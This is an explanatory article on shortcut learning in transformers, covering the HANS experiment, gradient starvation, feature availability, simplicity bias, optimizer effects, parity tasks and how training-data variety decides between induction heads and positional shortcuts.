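# Training data distribution and shortcut learning in transformers

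## What is a shortcut, and why does high accuracy not reveal it?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system gets good results using a rule other than the one its trainers intended. The system works on data that resemble its training data but fails when an accidental regularity it relies on disappears. Researchers have found shortcut learning in image recognition, medical diagnosis, robotics and language processing. It also affects transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, and the composition of the training data strongly influences which rule they learn.

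### How a transformer learns

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token's identity and its position in the sequence. The network can therefore pick out a token by either property, and several shortcuts arise from the difference between the two.

Tokens influence one another through attention. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study an attention layer stripped to its essentials, which in slightly simplified notation is

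output = V · X · softmax(Xᵀ · M · x)

Here X holds the vectors of all tokens so far, and x is the vector of the latest one. The matrix M scores the latest token against each token in X. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying X by the weights gives a weighted average of the token vectors, in which some tokens count for a lot and others for almost nothing. The matrix V turns that average into a score for every possible next token. Real models stack many such layers, with other components in between.

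Gradient descent sets the numbers in M and V. It computes a loss, which is high when the network gives the right token a low probability, moves each weight a little in the direction that would lower the loss, and repeats. Nothing in this process refers to the rule that the trainers have in mind. If two rules predict the training data equally well, they have the same loss, so something else must determine which one the network learns. One candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to adopt simpler predictive rules before, or instead of, more complex ones.

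Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Post-training uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs) to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. Each stage uses its own data, which has its own accidental regularities.

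### Shortcuts, spurious features and spurious correlations

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut. It sorts decision rules by which data they work on. Most conceivable rules do not fit even the training data. Some fit it only by memorising it, and fail on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on new examples from the same source but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The intended rule, the one the trainers want, works on both.

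Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. The network used location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on the observer.

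"Shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "spurious feature" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. In a set of photographs where most cows stand on grass, the link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, which is a fact about the data. The grass is a spurious feature, a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data without determining it. The shortcut is the rule "if there is grass, answer cow", and it exists only if a model has learned it.

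Models trained on the same data can differ in whether they learn a shortcut from a correlation in it. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several robot-control models on two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle. A model could therefore identify the task from the angle and ignore the written instruction. One small model, SmolVLA, never did this. Variants of it with a different pretrained vision-language component generally did worse, and the one built on a component called PaliGemma was especially prone to following the angle.

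### What 95% accuracy can hide

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 500 labeled A and 500 labeled B. A single cue, perhaps one word, indicates the correct label in 95% of the examples.

| | Cue points to A | Cue points to B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label A | 475 | 25 |
| Correct label B | 25 | 475 |

The shortcut gives the wrong answer on the 50 training examples in which cue and label disagree, which are called the minority examples. A test set drawn at random from the same data will have roughly the same proportion of minority examples. We can now compare a model that always follows the cue with one that follows the intended rule.

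| Test data | Cue rule | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training data | 95% | 100% |
| 250 examples in each cell | 50% | 100% |
| Minority examples only | 0% | 100% |

In practice no model is perfect, and this makes matters worse. A model that uses the intended rule but slips at random on 5% of all inputs also scores 95% on the ordinary test, exactly like the cue rule. More generally, if a is the accuracy on the examples where the cue is right and b the accuracy on the minority examples, then

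overall accuracy = 0.95 × a + 0.05 × b

A score of 97% is compatible with any b from 40% to 100%, even though it seems safely above what the cue alone can achieve. We can therefore learn very little about b from ordinary test accuracy, and b is what matters if the cue stops working.

### The HANS experiment

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the classic demonstration of shortcut learning in a transformer. It studies natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. A standard training set for this task was MNLI, with about 393,000 sentence pairs.

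McCoy and colleagues suspected that models follow a word-overlap rule, answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The rule is right when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still answers "entailment", which is wrong. In the MNLI training data, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so it is right about 89% of the time where it applies. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A network could handle those pairs by adding a second shortcut (such a negation means contradiction) without giving up the first.

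The HANS test set was built to find out what models had learned. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each, and the overlap rule gives the wrong answer in half of the templates. The hypotheses fall into three groups: those that merely reuse words from the premise, those that copy an unbroken stretch of it, and those that copy a complete grammatical unit. The sentences are plausible, so a model cannot rely on ruling out implausible events, such as books reading students. For constructions that depend on particular verbs, HANS uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in those constructions.

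BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on MNLI after fine-tuning. On HANS it scored as follows:

| HANS group | Overlap rule right | Overlap rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reused words | 95% | 16% |
| Copied stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Copied grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

The average over the six cells is about 55%, close to the 50% that always applying the rule would give. When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, BERT's accuracy was 0%.

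The test does not seem to have been too hard, since online workers averaged 76% on a sample of it and three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. The workers' result is more informative, as they were about equally accurate when the hypothesis followed (75%) and when it did not (77%). BERT also seems to have had the necessary grammar, because earlier work had found the same pretrained model good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mostly to the training data, and retraining supported this explanation. After they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT scored 100% in all six cells.

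Later experiments support the original finding. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment ten times. The model averaged 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the items. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scores 9.5% on the reused-words cases where the rule is wrong, with a spread of 9.8 points, so runs with similar MNLI scores can differ considerably on these cases.

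Later language models did much better on HANS. Min and colleagues cite 75% for ChatGPT-3.5 and measured 82% for GPT-4o, which scored 91% on MNLI. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had only been pretrained. These did poorly with no worked examples in the prompt and far better with even one. Leaked test items are an unlikely explanation, because Madaan and colleagues found little or no HANS material in the training data of two similar models they trained themselves.

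An overall HANS score can also be misleading. When Min and colleagues added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. The additions had made it answer "not entailed" more often, which helps on the items HANS is best known for, where that answer is correct. A model that always gave that answer would score 100% on the right-hand column of the table above without understanding the sentences.

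### Answers from the context and answers from the weights

In this experiment, BERT chooses among three labels. A model that predicts the next token can reach the right answer through many more shortcuts, which differ in where the answer comes from.

A language model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by using associations stored in its weights during training. This is called in-weights learning. In the prompt "apple blik, carrot dorp, pear blik, potato", the made-up word "blik" labels fruit and "dorp" labels vegetables, so the next word should be "dorp". The model can get this pattern only from the prompt. Using information in the prompt to solve a task, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

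One mechanism behind in-context learning is the induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text contains "Mrs Quill" and, a page later, "Mrs", the induction head puts forward "Quill". Kawata and colleagues set it against a positional shortcut, which copies from a fixed or calculable position, whatever token stands there. Consider the sequence

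k m **t o** r s **t**

The correct continuation is "o", because "o" followed "t" the first time. In their training data the two stretches of filler always have the same length, here two tokens each. The answer therefore always sits exactly in the middle, at position 4 of 7, and a model that copies the middle token can reach 100% training accuracy without matching anything. Shift the first pair one place to the left,

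k **t o** m r s **t**

and an induction head still gives "o", while the positional shortcut gives "m".

### Three ways to tell which rule a model uses

The second sequence is a conflict test, where the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. The right-hand column of the HANS table is another. Conflict tests give the most direct evidence about behaviour, but somebody has to suspect the shortcut first. McCoy and colleagues, for example, found the overlap rule because they were looking for it.

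Another approach is to keep certain combinations of features out of the training data. The model is trained on each feature but never on these combinations, so it cannot have memorised the answer. Gerigk and colleagues did this with their robots. In training, task A always came with camera angle A and task B with angle B, and the test swapped the pairings. They counted successes and, separately, the "shortcut rate", which is the share of swapped trials in which the robot attempted the task that had been paired with the camera angle in training. The separate count is useful because a robot may lack the skill to complete either task, so failure alone does not show which rule it was following.

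Held-out combinations can also expose a new shortcut created by retraining meant to fix another one. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on HANS-like data but left out examples in which a passive premise entails the conclusion, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". They kept the examples in which a passive premise does not entail the conclusion. BERT had classified all of the omitted kind correctly before the retraining, since word overlap was enough, but it got none right afterwards, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

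The remaining approach is to edit something and see whether the answer changes. The simplest edits are to the input. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all nouns from inference problems, which leaves many of them impossible for a human reader, and measured how much of its above-chance performance each system kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy after the edit − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

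They tested eight language models alongside older fine-tuned ones. Systems that answered directly kept 36 to 72% on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. The one model that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though on only 400 items per task. To check whether the models had simply memorised MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from recent Wikipedia sentences. Two language models that were not among the eight wrote most of the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. All eight models again kept more on the items in MNLI's style than on those without its cues, which makes shortcuts a better explanation than memorisation for the MNLI results. But surviving an edit does not always prove a shortcut. Many questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, also survive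 because a model can answer them from biomedical knowledge.

Researchers can also edit the network's internal computation. Gerigk and colleagues stopped the tokens that encode the robot's next action from attending to the image, one layer at a time, and measured whether the internal state moved towards the one typical of the instructed task or the one typical of the camera angle. The image pushed the state towards the angle in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the language instruction pulled it back later on, while in models prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction. The internal measure closely tracked how often the models took the shortcut, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across 21 combinations of model and camera setup. Such an edit can locate the path by which a cue reaches the output, but it requires access to the network's internals, which the makers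 of most commercial models do not give to outsiders.

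## Why does training favour one rule over another that fits the data?

When a shortcut and the intended rule have the same training loss, the choice between them depends on which pattern the network learns first and how much error that pattern leaves for others to correct. Researchers worked out most of the theory on networks simpler than transformers and have checked only parts of it on transformers.

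### Gradient starvation

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and give every example two numbers, a cue equal to 5y and an intended feature equal to y. Both reveal the label perfectly, but the cue's signal is five times as large. A logistic model computes

score = w₁ · cue + w₂ · feature

and converts the score into a probability for each label. If m = 5w₁ + w₂, the model gives the wrong label the probability q = 1 / (1 + eᵐ). Gradient descent then changes the weights at these rates:

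rate of w₁ = 5q  rate of w₂ = q

If both weights start at zero, w₁ stays five times as large as w₂. Because w₁ also multiplies a signal five times as large, the cue supplies 25/26 of the score, or 96%.

Both rates contain the factor q. As the cue makes the model more confident, q shrinks towards zero, so the intended feature stops receiving a gradient even though it is a good feature. By the time the model is 99% confident, w₂ has reached 0.18. If we remove the cue and train for the same time, w₂ reaches 1.30. On a conflict test where the cue points the wrong way, the model trained with the cue gives the correct label a probability of 1.4%.

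Training can favour one rule over another through gradient starvation, in which learning one feature hinders the learning of another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended it to features of different strength. By their definition, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger weakens the trained network's response to j. They proved that this happens in a two-class task with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights.

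Minority examples, on which the cue is wrong, keep the gradient from vanishing entirely. Suppose they make up 5% of the data. Their error stays large for as long as the model follows the cue. Once the model has fitted the other 95%, the two groups push the cue's weight in opposite directions and it stops growing, while w₂ continues to grow at roughly a fifth of its initial rate. In this linear model the intended feature therefore comes to determine the predictions, but this can take a long time, and a large network can also memorise the minority examples.

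Pezeshki and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, a network had to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label 80 to 90% of the time in the training set but only 10% of the time in the test set. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so a model using shape alone could reach at most 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test set, while the same training on greyscale images reached 73.0%. In a second experiment, on photographs of celebrities, a network classified hair as blond or dark with 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% in the worst group. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images.

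Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy was to penalise large output scores, which stops the network from becoming very confident on the basis of one feature. This raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. On the coloured digits, it raised test accuracy to 68.4%. When shown only colour, the network did as badly as the ordinary network, so it had still learned the colour. But it was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. For the digits, the researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions, which a developer unaware of the shortcut would not have.

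Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature is still predictive at test time, because it keeps the network from learning many weaker features that might lead it to overfit.

### Predictive features and available features

Training favoured the cue in the logistic example because it was larger, since both features predicted the label equally well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied availability by making a feature's signal larger, or by passing the feature through random nonlinear layers that the network had to undo.

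When two features are correlated, some reliance on the less predictive one can be statistically justified. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data and counted only the excess reliance as shortcut bias. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks leaned towards the more available one. They were also biased towards a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough, such as one that was right 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as large as that of a feature that was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, and linear ones had relatively little.

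There is a simple reason why linear models do better here. When the features are noisy, a single set of weights minimises the loss, and doubling a feature's signal merely halves its weight. (The logistic example behaves differently because both of its features are perfect, so many different weightings fit.) For a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived a condition under which it relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2:

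a₁ · μ₁ > a₂ · μ₂

Here a is the size of the feature's signal, and μ rises with the feature's predictivity. A feature that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28. By this formula, training favours the weaker predictor once its signal is about 24% larger than the stronger one's. The derivation uses several approximations, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

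People who design datasets can adjust a feature's availability as well as its correlation with the label. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. They made the background less available by removing its colour, removing patches of it or enlarging the bird. Each change raised accuracy on photographs where the background did not match the bird.

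### Transformers learn low-order statistics first

In text, the most available features are plausibly short statistical patterns. For example, in "The film was not bad, so I ___ it", "bad" alone suggests "hated", and only "not" and "bad" together suggest "liked". The link between "bad" and "hated" is an interaction between two tokens, while the correct inference is an interaction among three: "not", "bad" and "liked".

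Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, tested whether transformers learn such interactions in order of size. They developed a way to make "clones" of a natural-language dataset that keep the interactions between tokens only up to a chosen order. A clone of order two would preserve the link between "bad" and "hated" but not the effect of adding "not". Using these clones, they found that the prediction error for low-order interactions levelled off while the transformers were still learning higher-order ones.

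*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other studies that find the same order. In one from 2023, Refinetti and colleagues showed that classifiers first use differences between the averages of the classes, then correlations within the classes, and only later finer statistics. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to real data and found U-shaped loss curves. We would expect such a curve on artificial data that share only the low-order statistics of the real data, because the loss falls while the network relies on those statistics, then rises when it begins to rely on patterns that the artificial data lack.

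Michaelov and colleagues (2025), cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that very early in training, a language model's predictions track how common each word is. Soon afterwards they track how common word pairs are, then triples. This held across model sizes and architectures. Chang and Bergen (2025) located a part of the network that forms early and computes word-pair predictions.

None of this proves that a low-order pattern survives as a shortcut, because a model can stop relying on what it learned first. But *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin et al., 2024) cites earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues in which simple functions learned early continued to influence the fully trained model.

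### Learning as compression

The order in which a network learns rules does not explain when it gives up a simple rule for a better one. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain this by treating learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels.

Imagine that two people both have the inputs x, and one must send the labels y to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a rule p, which costs L(p) bits. The sender then transmits each label with the help of the rule, at a cost of −log₂ p(y | x) bits. A label that the rule predicted confidently costs almost nothing, and one that it confidently got wrong costs a lot. For N examples, the expected total is

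total cost = L(p) + N · (H + K(p))

H is the uncertainty that remains in the labels even for someone who knows the true probabilities. It is the same for every rule, so we can drop it. K(p) is the excess cost per example, the additional bits needed because the rule's probabilities differ from the true ones. The best rule is then the one that minimises

L(p) + N · K(p)

The sender pays for the rule once but pays the excess cost on every example. Suppose rule B is more complex than rule A but predicts better. B becomes the cheaper choice when N exceeds

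N* = (L(B) − L(A)) / (K(A) − K(B))

Suppose a hospital wants a model to diagnose a disease from scans. The model could learn a shortcut that uses a crude visual cue, or the intended rule, which uses signs of the disease. A third rule also identifies the hospital from marks on the scan and adjusts for that hospital's habits. This rule predicts best on data from the training hospitals but can fail at a new one.

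| Rule | Cost of rule (bits) | Excess cost per example | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 20,000 | Total, N = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | **400** | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Intended rule | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | **2,000** | 11,000 |
| Environment-specific rule | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | **6,000** |

The intended rule overtakes the shortcut at N = 900 / 0.25 = 3,600. The environment-specific rule overtakes the intended one at N = 5,000 / 0.05 = 100,000. More data therefore improves robustness only up to a point, after which it reduces it.

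These thresholds depend on the composition of the data. If the inputs otherwise determine the label, a cue that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 extra bits per example, close to the 0.30 in the table. A cue that is right 90% of the time needs about 0.47. So doubling the share of minority examples from 5% to 10% would move the first switch from 3,600 examples to about 2,100, if nothing else changed.

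To test the theory, Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) by training networks on ever larger datasets in which only one feature was informative. They added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned the feature. On this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. They then used the values for single features to predict what a network would learn when the features competed.

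The task was again to tell digits below 5 from the rest. In the first experiment, the digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time, and its shape always matched. Networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on shape when trained on larger ones.

The second experiment tested the less intuitive prediction that more data can do harm. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. They also used two environments with opposite colour codes, which made colour alone useless, but each image carried a small watermark that revealed its environment. Colour and watermark together predicted every label, including the flipped ones. To use them, a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each environment. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as the networks switched to the watermark.

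Across many versions of these experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched to shape earlier when the colour cue was less reliable, and switched away from the watermarks later when the set of watermarks was larger. These switches were gradual, whereas the theory predicts a jump because it considers only rules that use separate features.

These networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), not transformers. An MLP passes the whole input through a stack of fully connected layers, and these had two hidden layers of 256 units each. The method requires training a new network for every dataset size, which would have taken too much compute with larger networks. The thresholds for a large language model are unknown, and pretraining would change them. A pretrained model has already learned part of the intended rule, so it may need far fewer examples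 to adopt it during fine-tuning.

### The optimizer's part

The compression account describes which rule an ideal learner would choose. An actual network learns its rule through an optimizer, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights, and different optimizers can lead to different rules on the same data.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of examples, moves furthest in the directions where the signal is strongest. Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, rescales each update so that every direction has about equal strength. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) find that in simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time from the strongest to the weakest, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once and at the same speed.

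Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether this makes Muon better at avoiding shortcuts, since a strong cue should no longer keep the network from learning others. They used handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position indicated the answer. When the pixel indicated a different digit from the handwritten one, the network trained with SGD ended up following the handwritten digit more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. But the result depended on the pixel's brightness. With a faint pixel, the digit was the stronger feature, and SGD did better on images without the pixel. With a bright pixel, SGD relied on the pixel, and Muon did better on images without it. This comparison used each network's best point during training, which a developer could identify only with shortcut-free test images.

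They also trained a transformer with two layers, each with two attention heads, to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. With a step of 2, for example, the sequence runs 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The transformer trained with SGD handled −2 nearly as well as 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. SGD had concentrated the solution mostly in one head, while Muon had spread it more evenly over both. In this case, a bias towards simplicity helped the model find what the different steps had in common.

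By contrast, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) attributes better generalisation to a weaker simplicity bias. It studies SAM, an optimizer that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. On transformers, SAM has a weaker simplicity bias than gradient descent and generalises better. The two results are compatible if the value of the bias depends on whether the simplest strong pattern in the data is the intended one, as the experiment with the pixel's brightness suggests.

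Batch size may also affect which rule a network learns. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the intended feature. On coloured digits, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, and adding random noise to the images increased it. Their proof explains which part of the network grows, but it assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features.

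### Parity, where partial learning earns nothing

The most direct test of how transformers trade predictivity against availability is a parity task, which has no low-order statistics. The input is a string of d bits, and the label says whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If the hidden subset of 1011 is its first, third and fourth bits, it contains three ones, so the label is "odd". Knowing only some of the hidden bits gives no information about the label, so a network cannot learn the rule by improving a partial version of it. Experimenters can make the rule less available by lengthening the string, or less predictive by flipping some labels.

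Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and MLPs on such tasks. The transformers performed better with flipped labels, while the MLPs performed better with long strings. In this setting, transformers had a stronger simplicity bias, which made them less likely to memorise noise but made complex rules harder to learn.

In one experiment, five simple parities each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth, more complex one always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, neither MLPs nor transformers learned to use the reliable parity once it was 10 bits long, unless the unreliable ones had only 2 bits each. With unlimited fresh examples, the MLPs improved, but the transformers often did worse.

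This seems to contradict the compression account, in which more data should eventually justify the complex rule. The results for a single noiseless parity of 18 bits help explain the conflict. Each cell gives the transformer's training accuracy, then its test accuracy.

| Training examples | 10,000 training steps | Steps in proportion to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
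| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

The transformer given 80,000 examples did not fit its training data in the fixed number of steps, but it learned the rule perfectly with ten times as many. (The two step budgets are identical for 8,000 examples, so the difference in that row reflects variation between runs.) The compression account concerns networks trained until they stop improving. If training ends sooner, a larger and more varied dataset can keep the network from learning the complex rule.

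Some of the slowdown remained even when training steps increased in proportion to the number of examples. On 22-bit parities, the transformer reached 90% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. Paren's comparison of architectures is less reliable than these results, because at the same width setting the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, and the two were trained with different learning rates and regularisation.

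### Does "simple" just mean "frequent"?

Explanations based on simplicity are useful only if we can say what is simple before seeing what the network learns. This is difficult if we treat simplicity as a property of the rule alone, because it also depends on the architecture. In Paren's experiments, the rules that were hard for transformers differed from those that were hard for MLPs, and Hermann and colleagues found a bias in nonlinear networks that was nearly absent in linear ones. Marty and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring how simple each feature is for the same kind of network whose behaviour they want to predict, but their measurements apply only to that kind of network.

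Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may instead be biased only towards frequent patterns, which in natural data happen to be simple. Frequency clearly matters, as the original work on gradient starvation was about frequent features starving rare ones of gradient. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues both features were present in every example, and changing the size of one was enough to change which the network relied on. The pixel in the Muon experiment also appeared in every training image, and its brightness determined which optimizer did better.

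The objection is harder to dismiss for natural language. Any word pair occurs at least as often as a longer phrase that contains it, so a bias towards frequent patterns would also produce the observed progression from single words to pairs and triples. To distinguish this from a bias towards simple patterns, researchers would need text in which some complex patterns are as common as the simple ones.

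In grammar, the training data can change which rule the bias favours. To turn "The bird that can sing is asleep" into a question, the correct, hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, giving "Is the bird that can sing asleep?" A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary would give "Can the bird that sing is asleep?" Ahuja and colleagues argued in 2024 that transformers favour the hierarchical rule because it is simpler. Qin and colleagues object that simplicity doesn't explain why models learn the hierarchical rule after the linear one, or why some training runs never settle on it. They trained models on data of varying grammatical complexity and found that the mix of data determined which rule the models adopted.

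## When does a transformer copy by content, and when by position?

A transformer that has to copy a token from earlier in its input can find that token by content, using an induction head, or by position, using a positional shortcut. Kawata and colleagues designed a small copying task in which both methods give the right answer on every training example. They proved that the variety of the training data determines which method a simple transformer learns.

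### The copying task

The task is a general version of the earlier example "k m t o r s t", where the right answer is "o". Kawata and colleagues call the repeated token the trigger. With ℓ filler tokens in each gap, a sequence has the form

ℓ filler tokens · trigger · answer · ℓ filler tokens · trigger · ?

The trigger comes from a small set of n tokens that serve only as triggers. The answer and the filler are random tokens from the rest of the vocabulary.

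The gap length ℓ can differ between sequences, but the two gaps within a sequence have the same length. The second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at position ℓ + 2, which equals (T + 1)/2.

Sequences with unequal gaps are conflict tests. Kawata and colleagues count a model as generalising only if it is right for every pair of gap lengths that fits in the context.

The shortcut never fails on the training data, so the data contain no minority examples. If a model still learns the induction head, it cannot be because the data penalised the shortcut.

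### What the first gradient step favours

The model is the single attention layer described earlier. Its key-query matrix, M, determines how much the latest token attends to each token, and V turns the result into scores for the next token. Each token's vector has three parts, which encode its position, its identity and the identity of the preceding token. All weights start at zero. Training consists of one gradient step on V, then one large step on M.

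While M is zero, the model attends equally to all T tokens, giving each a weight of 1/T. The step on V can only capture the crude pattern that the next token is likely to be one that has already occurred. After this step, every token in the context raises its own score.

The step on M then increases attention to the tokens that raised the correct answer's score. These are the answer's first appearance and the next token, whose vector also contains the answer as its preceding token. The answer differs from sequence to sequence, so its identity averages out, but the regularities in its position and in the trigger coming just before it remain.

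With one gap length and one trigger, M therefore consists mainly of two terms. Here "A → B" means that a latest token with property A attends to tokens with property B:

M ≈ (1/T) · [position T → positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3]
  + (1/T) · [trigger → tokens preceded by the trigger]

The positional term implements the shortcut, and the induction term implements an induction head. The model learns both at the same time, and on a conflict test the two terms direct attention to different tokens.

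Varying the gap length shifts the balance toward copying by content. Each gap length has its own positional link, such as position 9 → 5 for ℓ = 3 and position 11 → 6 for ℓ = 4, and only sequences with that gap length strengthen it. Every sequence strengthens the induction term, because it is the same for all gap lengths.

Adding triggers has the opposite effect. The positional links are the same for all triggers, but each trigger needs an induction link of its own, which only 1/n of the sequences strengthen. If q(ℓ) is the share of sequences with gap length ℓ, and T(ℓ) = 2ℓ + 3, then

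strongest positional link = largest value of q(ℓ) / T(ℓ)
induction link per trigger = (1/n) · sum of q(ℓ) / T(ℓ) over all ℓ

The following values leave out factors that both have in common.

| Gap lengths in training | Triggers | Strongest positional link | Induction link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 3 only | 2 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8, equally often | 2 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
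| 3 to 8, equally often | 5 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

With two triggers, the shortcut has a two-to-one advantage over the induction head when the training data has one gap length, but the induction head has a two-to-one advantage when there are six. Kawata and colleagues trained models on these two datasets, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, and inspected M. The model trained only on gaps of 3 had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a comparatively weak induction term. In the model trained on gaps of 3 to 8, the positional information was spread across many weak links, and the induction term dominated.

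### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues summarise the variety of the gap lengths in one number, the max-sum ratio:

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) / (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all ℓ)

This is the strongest positional link divided by the induction term before it is split among the triggers. It uses ℓ in place of T, which changes the result only by a limited factor. If all gaps are 3 tokens long, R is 1. If the lengths 3 to 8 are equally common,

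R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 0.27

For lengths 10 to 15, R is about 0.20. Both ranges contain six lengths, but the longer gaps contribute more evenly to the sum. The shortest gap counts 2.7 times as much as the longest in the range 3 to 8, but only 1.5 times as much in the range 10 to 15.

The main theorem has two thresholds for R, both of order 1/n. The trained model gives the right answer for every pair of gap lengths when R is below the lower threshold, and fails on some sequences when R is above the upper one. Kawata and colleagues prove the failure by constructing a sequence whose filler is a single repeated token. The model attends to the position where the answer would have been in training and outputs the filler token there.

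The theorem shows that with ten times as many triggers, R has to be roughly ten times lower. It does not give the constants in front of 1/n, so we cannot use it to calculate whether R = 0.27 is low enough for two triggers. It also does not cover values between the thresholds.

The choice between the two mechanisms is nearly all-or-nothing because the step on M is large. If one token's attention score exceeds another's by 0.1, softmax gives it 1.1 times the weight. If a larger step multiplies both scores by 100, the higher-scoring token gets about 22,000 times the weight. The stronger term then determines almost the whole output, even if it was only slightly stronger at first.

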